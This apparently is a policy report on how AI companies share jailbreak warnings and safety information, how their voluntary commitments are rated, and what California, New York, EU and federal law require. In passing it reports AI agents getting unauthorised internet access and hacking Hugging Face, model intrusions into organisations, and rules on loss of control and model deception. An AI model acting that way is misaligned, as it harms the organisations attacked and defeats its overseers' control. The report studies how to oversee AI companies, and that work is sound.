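Trump said that the companies were "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*), but nothing in the four layers lets one company inspect another. Elon Musk, who signed for xAI, had suggested earlier that month that competing companies test one another's models before release, but the accord does not include this.

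A committee of each company's board reviews the company's compliance with the accord, using reports from an internal team and from an auditor the company has hired. A legal commentary on Mondaq points out that the accord does not define independence for auditors, prescribe their methods or require anyone to publish their findings. It also does not explain what a board committee must do when an auditor finds a serious problem. Kumari adds in *US AI accord* that the government appoints no common auditor. Two signatories could therefore both pass audits that used very different tests.

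The task force can ask about progress, but the accord gives no federal agency the job of supervising compliance. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) names Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, as the task force's chair and notes that missing a date carries no penalty. Clayton ran the SEC from 2017 to 2020, so he knows how a government supervises a self-regulatory body. The SEC could reject FINRA's rules, but the accord doesn't give the task force that power over the companies' standards.

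Existing consumer protection law might help. The FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers, so it could bring a case against a company that advertised an independent audit and never had one. But it would have much more trouble learning that an auditor had found weak controls if the finding was unpublished. The White House also hasn't encouraged this approach. Trump left the FTC out when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

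The signatories also promised to meet regularly to develop safety standards and best practices. This is the part of the accord closest to information sharing, and CNA's list of the December milestones includes no date for it. The accord doesn't set up a confidential channel or limit how companies may use what they hear. It also gives them no antitrust protection at these meetings, because it isn't a law. If the companies want to discuss jailbreaks there, they will need an agreement like the FMF's, which xAI and Nvidia have not signed.

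### Who is missing

Only Anthropic, Google and OpenAI take part in all three arrangements. Amazon and Microsoft belong to the FMF but did not sign the accord, while Nvidia and xAI signed the accord but do not belong to the FMF. A jailbreak that Microsoft reports through the FMF may therefore never reach xAI, and the accord's auditors have no role at Microsoft. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* reported on 4 December that Microsoft, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI had signed the Dumfries House Principles, a set of ten principles brokered by Britain. The overlapping pledges make it hard for an outsider to work out what any one company has promised.

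Test contractors are missing too. Irregular saw the same faulty test affect four developers, but it belongs to none of these bodies.

No company headquartered in China or Europe takes part in any of the three. The French developer Mistral promised to work toward sharing information when it signed the Seoul commitments in 2024, but it is not a member of the FMF, which does most of the sharing. The FMF's planned pilot with non-member developers could help Mistral without giving it a vote.

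Mistral and most Chinese developers release open-weight models, which people can download and run on their own computers. Meta and Nvidia have also released such models, so the FMF and the accord each include at least one company with experience of them. Developers of open-weight models need to hear about a dangerous ability before release, because they can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. A company that runs its model only on its own machines can still fix a jailbreak after release.

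#### Why Chinese companies are hard to include

The FMF's members use their channel partly to catch companies that copy their models. Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers of such copying, and members could hardly discuss the evidence with those developers present. American export controls also make it legally risky to include Chinese companies. FIRST, an international association of computer security teams, exists to help teams in different countries respond to attacks together, but it suspended the Chinese company Huawei in 2019 because of such controls.

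Since 2021, Chinese law has required software makers to report security flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days. An American developer that warned a Chinese one about such a flaw would have to assume that the Chinese government might learn of it before anyone had fixed it.

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu, signed safety commitments through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a body with close ties to the Chinese government. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models for dangers, protect their data and infrastructure, tell the public more about their safety work, and support research on frontier risks.

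Much of what the Chinese commitments contain resembles what American companies promised in 2023. The main difference from the Seoul text, which Zhipu also signed, is that they do not ask companies to hold back a model when its risks pass a threshold. They cover what each company does with its own models and provide no channel like the FMF's for exchanging jailbreaks. The Chinese government provides some of the missing supervision by requiring a security assessment before many chatbots reach the public, but those assessments give a lot of weight to political content, and a company could pass one without testing how well its model moves through a water company's network.

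American and Chinese developers could still exchange warnings that reveal nothing valuable, such as advice to check that sealed tests have no internet access. A company could publish a warning like that. Governments may have to act as go-betweens for more sensitive warnings.

### The charge of shutting out competitors

Companies outside these bodies suspect the members of protecting their market position. In September, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to the dominant companies writing them.

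Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, has made a similar criticism. According to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new regulations, and warned that this could look like "moat digging". His opinion is especially important because the FTC would help write the antitrust guidance that the FMF's director has requested.

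A safety rule can keep competitors out even if nobody intends it to. Suppose every frontier model needs an outside audit that costs $5 million. That is 0.01% of annual revenue for a company that brings in $50 billion, but 25% for one that brings in $20 million. The smaller company may give up on building a frontier model.

Incumbents can also capture the vote. In 1980 American makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring feared competition from plastic ones, which a fire-safety association was about to approve in its model code. The steel makers, who argued that plastic was a fire hazard, recruited 230 new members to vote at the association's annual meeting, and the plastic pipes lost by 394 votes to 390. In 1988 the Supreme Court refused to shield the leading steel maker from antitrust liability, but by then its competitors had lost years of sales.

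A sharing body can also do harm by leaving outsiders uninformed. If the FMF's members hear about a jailbreak in March and Cohere hears about it in June, Cohere's model is easier to abuse for three months. Customers who compare the models during that time may conclude that Cohere cares less about safety. The same problem arises when the rules are private. The White House met leading developers in August and agreed on a framework for frontier models, but did not publish it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller AI companies were unhappy about this.

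#### The companies' reply

The companies can answer that they asked for public oversight first. On 2 June, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework, which *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes as building on state laws. The Standards Authority became a purely private plan only after the draft executive order had failed. Hassabis also gave a practical reason for relying on industry money, since a testing body needs very good staff and a lot of computing power. Amodei asked only for a narrow antitrust waiver.

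Cost is a good argument for involving industry, because the US government's own testing office has a small budget and would struggle to compete with AI companies for staff. But companies can fund the body without governing it. FINRA's members, for example, provide most of its money but hold a minority of the seats on its board.

Asking for regulation is a weaker defence, because Ferguson's complaint is that large companies want both regulation and exemptions. An incumbent may sincerely want a rule for safety reasons and still profit from its effect on smaller competitors. The critics have interests too. Cohere competes with the companies it accuses and would gain if they had to slow down and it did not.

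Nobody can settle the question of motive, so it is more useful to look at how the body treats outsiders. The Standards Authority could publish its tests, charge fees in proportion to revenue, and let a rejected company appeal to someone who works for none of the members. It could apply each rule according to what a model can do, so that a small developer of harmless models pays nothing. The FMF could send urgent jailbreak warnings to any developer that agrees to protect them, whether or not it is a member. Members would lose the advantage of hearing first, so their willingness to accept this would be fair evidence that they want the exchange to improve safety.

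## Judging whether companies keep their promises

A sharing arrangement is worth having if it prevents harm. Nobody can count the attacks it has prevented, so people judging it have to look for earlier signs of success, and a company can produce some of those signs without making anyone safer.

### Activity, use and outcome

Suppose six developers send one another 40 jailbreaks in three months. The 40 messages count as activity. If the recipients try the jailbreaks on their own models, find that 15 work, and fix 12 of the weaknesses, those fixes count as use. The outcome is the harm that the fixes prevent, such as an attack on a water company that a criminal abandons because no model will write the code.

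| Measure | Can outsiders observe it today? | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Activity: warnings sent | Barely; the FMF gives no count | Members can send trivial items, and a fall in the number may only mean that jailbreaks have become rarer |
| Use: safeguards changed | Only if a company or an outside evaluator reports it | The company might have made the same change without the warning |
| Outcome: harm avoided | Almost never | Catastrophic attacks are rare with or without sharing |

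The FMF reports improvements that would count as use of shared information. But even a published number of fixes would overstate the benefit of sharing, because developers find many jailbreaks themselves and replace their models often.

Members could measure how much sharing helps recipients fix jailbreaks by sending a randomly chosen half of their less serious jailbreaks at once and the other half 30 days later. They would leave out urgent jailbreaks, which nobody should delay sharing. If recipients had fixed 80% of the first half by day 30, and 50% of the second half without having been told about them, sharing would account for the difference of 30 percentage points. An evaluator could publish that result without revealing the jailbreaks.

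Outcomes are much harder to measure. If the chance of a catastrophic attack without sharing were 5% each year, there would still be a 77% chance of no attack in five years. Five years without an attack would therefore be weak evidence that sharing worked.

Outsiders can check more when companies give them internal access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and told it how they monitored AI inside the company. METR was studying the risk that AI agents would act against their developers' intentions. An evaluator with similar access could read a company's log of incoming warnings and check what its staff did about each one.

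### Scoring the White House promises

Most studies of whether AI companies keep their promises rely on public documents. The most detailed study of the 2023 White House commitments, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), scores all 16 companies that eventually signed. It divides the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and gives a company a point for each indicator supported by enough evidence in the company's own public documents up to the end of 2024. Two of the researchers scored every company separately. They agreed on 76% of the scores and settled the rest with their colleagues.

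The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which had signed a year after the first companies, scored lowest, at 13%. The average for information sharing was also 53%, but scores varied widely across its four indicators.

| Indicator | Companies that got the point | What earned it |
|---|---|---|
| Belongs to a forum for sharing | 16 of 16 | Membership of a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute |
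| Shares with other companies | 9 of 16 | Evidence of sharing that went beyond publishing |
| Its forum shares information on risks | 7 of 16 | Mostly membership of the FMF |
| Shares non-public information with government | 2 of 16 | OpenAI's and Anthropic's agreements to let the institute test their models |

A company could therefore get a quarter of the marks for joining a group, even if it never told the group anything. The evidence also stopped three months before the FMF's members signed their sharing agreement, so they earned points for belonging to a forum that shared information on risks before its main channel for doing so was finished. OpenAI and Anthropic both scored 100% for information sharing, meaning that a suitable document existed for each indicator.

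The FMF's six members had the six highest overall scores, averaging 74% against 41% for the other companies. Membership directly explains little of this gap, since each indicator is worth only 3.3 percentage points. Large companies with established safety teams were probably more likely both to join the FMF and to publish the documents that earned points, so the scores don't show that joining made a company more careful.

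Relying on public evidence can also make a company look worse than it is. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, so a company could keep the others without telling anyone. This matters most for the security of model weights, the files that make up a trained model, because describing the defences in detail could help a thief. In the paper's summary, eleven companies scored zero on this commitment. The average score is 17% in one part of the paper and 23% in another, because Palantir is listed once with no points and once with full marks.

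Other scores may be too generous, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for a constructive step even when the company also did something that worked against it. They were stricter about information sharing. Meta claimed to have met that commitment by publishing material about its models, but they counted this as public reporting rather than information sharing. They recommend that companies publish what they have done for each commitment, for example six months after making it. For information sharing, this would be most useful if companies listed warnings sent separately from safeguards changed.

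### Newer ratings

It is easier to check whether a company has published a safety framework. Nine months after the deadline in the Seoul commitments, eight of the 20 signatories had not published one, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks that companies had published against 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. Any company could have raised its score to 54% by adopting the best existing commitment on every criterion. No company came close to setting a measurable standard for its safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks.

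A high score on this scale means that a company has made more promises, or clearer ones, not that it has kept them. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which had committed to sharing evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document where developers usually report them. xAI's draft framework had also contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4 exceeded the draft's cyber thresholds, and the final version, published a month after the model's release, left the thresholds out. A draft isn't a promise, but a company that sets its limits after testing a model can choose limits the model already meets.

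The choice of criteria affects the ranking too. Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind here, but another rating, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5% because it also covered what the companies did outside their frameworks. The researchers worked at SaferAI, which had helped write the framework of G42, the Emirati company that came third. They disclose this and publish their reasons for every score, so readers can check for favouritism.

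The latest broad rating is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Seven experts graded nine companies, using public material and the companies' answers to a survey. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The index's grades for information sharing ranged from B+ to D-, and six of the nine companies got a D+ or worse. This category has ten indicators and also rewards openness towards the public, so a good grade is weak evidence that a company warns its competitors.

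OpenAI did best in the index's risk assessment category, helped by its wide range of tests and its work with outside testers. The experts used evidence up to 3 June, so they could not mark OpenAI down for its agents' unauthorised internet access in late May, which the company had not disclosed by then.

An outsider who can see private evidence can judge a company's reasoning as well as check whether it published what it promised. METR (2026) reviewed a section of Anthropic's first Risk Report, which argued that there was very little catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models automating research. Anthropic gave METR additional private material for the review. In its original review, METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim, which is different from finding that the risk was high. METR later published an updated review alongside the original. A yes-or-no indicator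 could not have caught the lack of adequate support, because Anthropic had published the report it promised.

### A promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 was the first framework of its kind. It committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Many people understood this as a promise to pause if the safeguards weren't ready. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which dropped that commitment.

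The old promise was never absolute. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency" involving a reckless competitor. From the second version on, Anthropic could do so if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, concedes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people could easily have got the impression that the promise was binding.

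Anthropic's main reason for the change was competition. It argued that if one careful developer paused while the others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, repeats this argument but admits that "this situation has not yet arisen". So the company changed its promise in anticipation of a choice it had not yet faced.

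Some of the other reasons had little to do with competitors. Anthropic had found its capability thresholds much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, which made it hard to call the risk low, but those tests weren't enough to prove the risk was high. A long laboratory trial didn't settle the question either, and more powerful models were available by the time it ended. Anthropic had also hoped governments would act by the time its models became this capable, but the US government had not. Some of the security it might need against the most capable states was not yet possible, according to the research organisation RAND.

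Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. This is a good argument for changing the policy, but it also suggests that outsiders should not let a company alone decide when its promise applies.

Version 3.0 kept the existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, and separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry. It also introduced regular Risk Reports and a public list of safety goals. In April, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's board, the power to ask for outside reviews of the reports. These additions make it easier to see what Anthropic is doing, but the goals are not binding and the company grades its own progress. The rewrite also removed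 references to cyber operations, which the old policy had listed only as a capability under assessment. The policy alone therefore gave little basis for judging Anthropic on its models' intrusions into three organisations that year.

A company can improve its record by loosening its promise. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished a set of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. The next version of its policy extended the interval to six months. A rater who counted only missed deadlines would have recorded an improvement. The company said the longer interval would prevent rushed, lower-quality testing, which is plausible, and it deserves credit for reporting such a minor lapse.

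Williams and Freund disliked the 2026 rewrite at first but came to see it more positively, because they preferred an honest account of the company's limits to a promise it wouldn't keep. They worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse. By June, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause, according to the Future of Life Institute. It is hard to tell how much of this was imitation, since OpenAI had already reserved the right in April 2025 to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

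A company's promises are also an imperfect guide to what it will do. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it was still free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, and it later postponed training its next model, even though its policy no longer contained the pledge to pause.

#### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic still has some commitments that apply only if it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. Such promises can solve part of the competition problem, but a company needs good information about every rival to apply them. Suppose a company will adopt an expensive safeguard only if it is at least 80% sure that all five of its competitors have adopted it. If it is 95% sure about each one, and their decisions are independent, it is only 77% sure about all five (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77). The company would not have to adopt the safeguard, even though all six companies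 might be willing to. Outside evaluators who checked the safeguard at every company could remove most of that doubt.

### The record in other industries

AI companies have not shared safety information for long enough to show what this achieves over decades. Chemical companies, nuclear operators and social media platforms have each tried similar arrangements.

#### Chemical plants

American chemical companies launched Responsible Care in 1988, four years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Their trade association required members to follow codes on pollution, accident prevention and other subjects. It could expel companies that ignored the codes, but in practice it did not.

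King and Lenox tested the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used data on about 3,600 plants from 1987 to 1996 and compared each plant's emissions, weighted by toxicity, with those of similar-sized plants in the same line of business. Members polluted more than comparable companies to begin with, and they improved more slowly than non-members after the programme started. King and Lenox concluded that companies could use membership to protect their reputations without making the improvements the programme called for.

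In 2013 Gamper-Rabindran and Finger estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16%, using a method meant to account for which companies chose to join. But in another study that year, they found that membership cut the likelihood of accidents by about 69%. A plausible explanation is that companies have more reason to prevent accidents, which damage their own plants, than pollution, which mostly harms the neighbours. Both results describe the programme before the association required outside certification.

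King and Lenox could detect the failure only because federal law required both members and non-members to report their emissions. Nobody has comparable figures on how often each company's AI models help attackers.

#### Nuclear plants

US nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island, and every operator is a member. About every two years, a team that includes staff from other operators visits each plant and grades it. INPO tells chief executives how their plants compare, and the industry's insurer considers the grades when setting premiums.

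The political scientist Joseph Rees studied INPO in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to nuclear companies' fear that a serious accident at one plant would turn the public against all of them. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but this peer pressure did not bring enough change until the regulator stepped in. In 1987 the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission learned that operators had been sleeping on duty and shut the plant, which stopped it from earning money. INPO then told the owner's board how badly its managers had performed, and the company's top executives left.

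US reactors produced about 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980 and 88% in 2000. Reliable plants tend to have fewer emergency shutdowns, so the increase is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that INPO made them safer. Every operator joined INPO, so there was no comparison group, and the NRC tightened its own rules over the same period. Both organisations also missed years of corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In 2002 workers found that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin lining.

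Nuclear operators had another advantage because most of them sold electricity in separate regions and had little to lose by helping one another. The presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill made this point in 2011 when it considered INPO as a model for oil companies, which compete and guard their technology. But competition doesn't necessarily make companies less safe. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared reactors before and after their sale to companies in competitive electricity markets, and found that safety did not get worse and improved on some measures. The NRC and INPO still monitored those companies.

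#### Terrorist videos

In December 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced a shared database of terrorist images and videos, which the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism later took over. A company that finds a video adds its hash, a kind of digital fingerprint. The others can then search their own sites for matches, and each company decides for itself what to remove.

A gunman's livestream of his attack on mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, tested the system in March 2019. Facebook reported that it removed 1.5 million copies in 24 hours. It blocked 1.2 million of them during upload, but about 300,000 got past the upload filter. It also added fingerprints of more than 800 altered versions to the database for other companies to use. These figures on use are unusually good, but they come from Facebook and don't show how many copies other companies caught with its fingerprints.

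The companies created an emergency procedure after Christchurch. When a gunman streamed his attack in Buffalo, New York, in 2022, the streaming service Twitch stopped the video within two minutes. But Streamable, a smaller site, acted more slowly, and a copy there got more than three million views before it was removed.

A review that the forum commissioned from the consultancy BSR (2021) found that the database contained mostly Islamist material and much less from the far right, because the companies had relied heavily on a United Nations list of terrorist groups. Outsiders can't inspect the database to see how well the companies have corrected this, or how often it contains lawful material such as news reports.

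### Which conditions AI companies meet

The table compares these arrangements with the sharing of AI safety information in late 2026.

| Condition | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | Terrorist-content database | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can measure results | Yes, for emissions | Partly, through the NRC | Mostly from companies' own figures | No |
| Independent people inspect members | No | Yes, at every plant | No | At some companies, with limited access |
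| Poor performance costs money | Rarely | Yes, through insurance and possible closure | Not through the database | Not through the FMF |
| Members benefit directly from complying | Yes for accidents, less for pollution | Yes | Yes, it saves them work | Yes for some warnings, less for delaying a model |

Exchanging jailbreaks is much like using the terrorist-content database. The recipient can act on a warning immediately and with little effort, which reduces its own risk of embarrassment. Jailbreaks are harder to handle than copies of a video because a small change in wording may get past a fix, but companies still have a reason to try. This kind of sharing can probably do some good without penalties, as long as members contribute instead of waiting for one another.

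A promise to hold back a profitable model is closer to the promise to cut pollution, because the company pays for the delay while most of the benefit goes to other people. Responsible Care's record gives little reason to trust such a promise without inspection and a penalty for breaking it. The weakening of AI companies' pause pledges supports the same conclusion, but less strongly, because nobody knows whether any of the companies would have paused.

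AI companies share some of the nuclear operators' fear of a disaster that would hurt them all, but they compete for the same customers, so a modest incident at one company may bring business to its rivals. They are more likely to help one another when the danger could bring restrictions on all of them. Their record on small incidents may therefore understate how well they would cooperate on a large one. But if they don't cooperate on small incidents, they could also lack practice when a large one happens.

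Embedded evaluators are AI's closest equivalent to INPO's inspection teams. Unlike those teams, they don't examine every member by a common method, and no insurer or regulator routinely acts on their findings. The US government's order against Anthropic in June 2026 followed a reported jailbreak, not a failed inspection. Anthropic and OpenAI could ask METR, which works with both, to examine how each handled the same set of FMF warnings. They would need the other members' permission, and if the members refused, the public would learn something about how willing they are to be checked.

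## Deciding which duties should be law

Six companies can exchange jailbreaks under a private agreement, but it can't stop a seventh from releasing a dangerous model. Somebody also has to set test methods, report serious incidents and check what companies claim. Companies can handle some of these tasks through voluntary sharing alone and others with help from the law, but the rest need a regulator.

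### Six kinds of work

Exchanging early warnings works best when it is voluntary and has legal support. A legal duty to send every jailbreak to competitors would be hard to enforce, because a regulator would struggle to tell whether a company had found one and kept quiet. A company could also comply by sending hundreds of trivial ones. The law can do more good by removing companies' reasons to withhold warnings, through antitrust guidance and a permanent version of CISA 2015's protections.

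Companies can work out test methods themselves, because they have the models, the computing power and many of the specialists, and they can replace a bad test in weeks. But a government should make the final decision on the pass mark. If A decides that three successful attacks in ten is too many, it is deciding how much danger the water company's customers should accept, and it can earn more by setting the limit higher.

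Voluntary sharing is unreliable for serious incidents. In 2026, some companies disclosed theirs within days, but Google took about seven weeks, and the companies with the most damaging information have the strongest reasons to withhold it.

Outside evaluators can check a company's claims by agreement, as METR does at Anthropic, but the company can narrow their access or end the arrangement. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. So this work also needs legal support, which could include guaranteed access and having someone other than the company choose the evaluator.

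A company can stop its own release, but voluntary sharing gives it no power to stop anyone else's. Competitors that agreed to stop together could face an antitrust suit, and a voluntary body has no power over companies that refuse to join.

### What the law already requires

California's *SB 53*, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. The framework must describe how the company approaches national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". The law therefore relies on industry standards without making any particular one compulsory.

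SB 53 turns a company's own promises into legal duties. If A's framework rules out releasing a model that fails the water-company test, and A releases one anyway, the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. But A can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The penalty is also small compared with the $100 million in delayed sales from the earlier example.

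The law also created a confidential channel from companies to the state. Large developers assess the catastrophic risk from using their own models internally and send summaries to the Office of Emergency Services. The California Legislature exempted such reports from the state's public records law, which removes one reason companies give for not sharing information.

Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the public (Brookings). The main weakness is the definition of an incident. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer can count without an injury, but only if this happens outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. California officials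 said the Hugging Face attack did not meet the threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require large developers to publish their safety protocols and to report incidents within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. The legislature's first version would also have banned releases that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law omits this ban. Illinois also has a frontier AI law, SB 315.

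Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if that is higher, so a company with $50 billion in revenue could be fined up to $1.5 billion.

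A code of practice, which independent experts drafted with help from companies and others, fills in the details. Signing it is voluntary. Meta refused in 2025, so it has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act. This is a sensible way to use industry expertise, because a company that rejects the code still has the same legal duty.

| Work | Can voluntary sharing do it? | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
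|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanging early warnings | With legal support | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Setting test methods | Yes, except for the pass mark | Company describes its methods and use of standards | Company publishes its protocol | Code sets out how to test, until EU standards are ready |
| Reporting serious incidents | No | 15 days, or 24 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
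| Verifying claims | With legal support | Company describes its use of outside assessors | A state office assesses developers | Code asks for outside tests, with exceptions; Commission can run its own |
| Stopping an unsafe release | Only the company's own | No power to stop it | No power to stop it | Commission can have a model restricted or withdrawn |
| Covering companies that refuse to join | No | Yes, above set sizes | Yes, above set sizes | Yes, if they offer models in the EU |

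GovAI points out that even the EU's rules don't require an independent outside investigation after an incident. OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face attack, but METR and Redwood could examine the agents' messages only because OpenAI invited them.

### Using older laws

Governments can also act without new AI laws. The FTC has opened an inquiry into several leading AI companies under its general power over unfair or deceptive business practices. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) expects the agency to compel executives to testify and companies to hand over documents. The FTC could therefore obtain evidence that the FMF has no power to demand.

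The ban on deception works best against a company that has made a clear promise. If A tells customers that it tests its models under constant oversight, but nobody is watching at night, the FTC has a specific claim to prove false. If A promised nothing, the agency would have to show that A's conduct was unfair, which is harder, so relying on this law alone would encourage companies to promise less. The FTC also usually can't fine a company for a first offence of this kind. It has to obtain an order first, and can then seek penalties if the company breaks it.

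CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, accusing it of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law by failing to secure and monitor its tests. The nuisance claim matters because it concerns the danger itself and doesn't depend on OpenAI having broken a promise. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) adds that Bonta wants a judge to order changes at the company and make it give up profits from the practices he calls risky.

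He is also seeking $2,500 per violation (Bonk, 2026, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*). The total would be trivial if the court counted one attack as one violation, but $2.5 billion if it counted each of a million customers who had read a false promise. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that the company has published detailed reports. Whoever wins, a lawsuit like this comes after the incident and may take years.

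### The proposals in California

On 18 November, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations for new legislation. Under the plan, the state would set minimum safety standards and independent evaluators would test models throughout development and use (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). California already passed a law on independent verification organisations in September (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). The new plan would make their oversight compulsory.

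The state would license evaluators and might assign them to companies. Evaluators would give officials their unredacted findings, whereas Anthropic can currently redact the reports METR publishes. Companies would have 48 hours to report most incidents. They would also have to report any loss of control, even if it hurt no one. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026) illustrates this change with the Hugging Face attack.

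California would also gain the power to order a shutdown. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control. The order would take effect immediately, but the company could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that worked and lift it once the danger had passed.

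The most contested idea may be a cap on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors. Companies would report every quarter how much of their computing power goes to AI systems doing AI research, and the state could limit that share. A company might evade the limit by relabelling the research as ordinary software work, so a law would need to define AI research tightly. Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, strongly supports the cap but notes that the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, left it out when he welcomed the plan.

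None of this is law. Wiblin explains that an ordinary bill passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028. The California legislature could make it take effect immediately with a two-thirds vote. Becerra could also call a special session, and a law passed there would take effect about three months after the session. Companies might then challenge the law in court, for instance by arguing that California is regulating conduct outside its borders.

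A separate bill from state senator Josh Becker would require major developers to devote a set share of their research to safety, according to KALW's *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI* (2026). Compliance is easier to check than whether a model is safe, but a company could meet the target with research that does little to reduce risk.

### The proposals in Congress

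The main federal bill is the FRONTIER Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the version that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced in July, which includes independent audits, incident reporting and heavier duties for larger developers. The Commerce Secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

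The sponsors wanted uniform national rules, and a June draft would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Representative Lori Trahan, a Democratic co-author, is now revising the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that her version would override only weaker state laws. It would also expand incident reporting and require audits of recursive self-improvement. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes.

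The current bill will lapse when this Congress ends in January, so someone will have to introduce it again. Democrats will then have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If President Trump vetoed the bill and everyone voted, overriding him would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to join them.

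Anthropic has pitched its own, narrower bill. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that evaluators would have to tell the Commerce Department about an imminent danger within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. The department could then ask a federal judge to suspend the model. No other part of the government could, which would prevent a repeat of June's sudden order against Anthropic.

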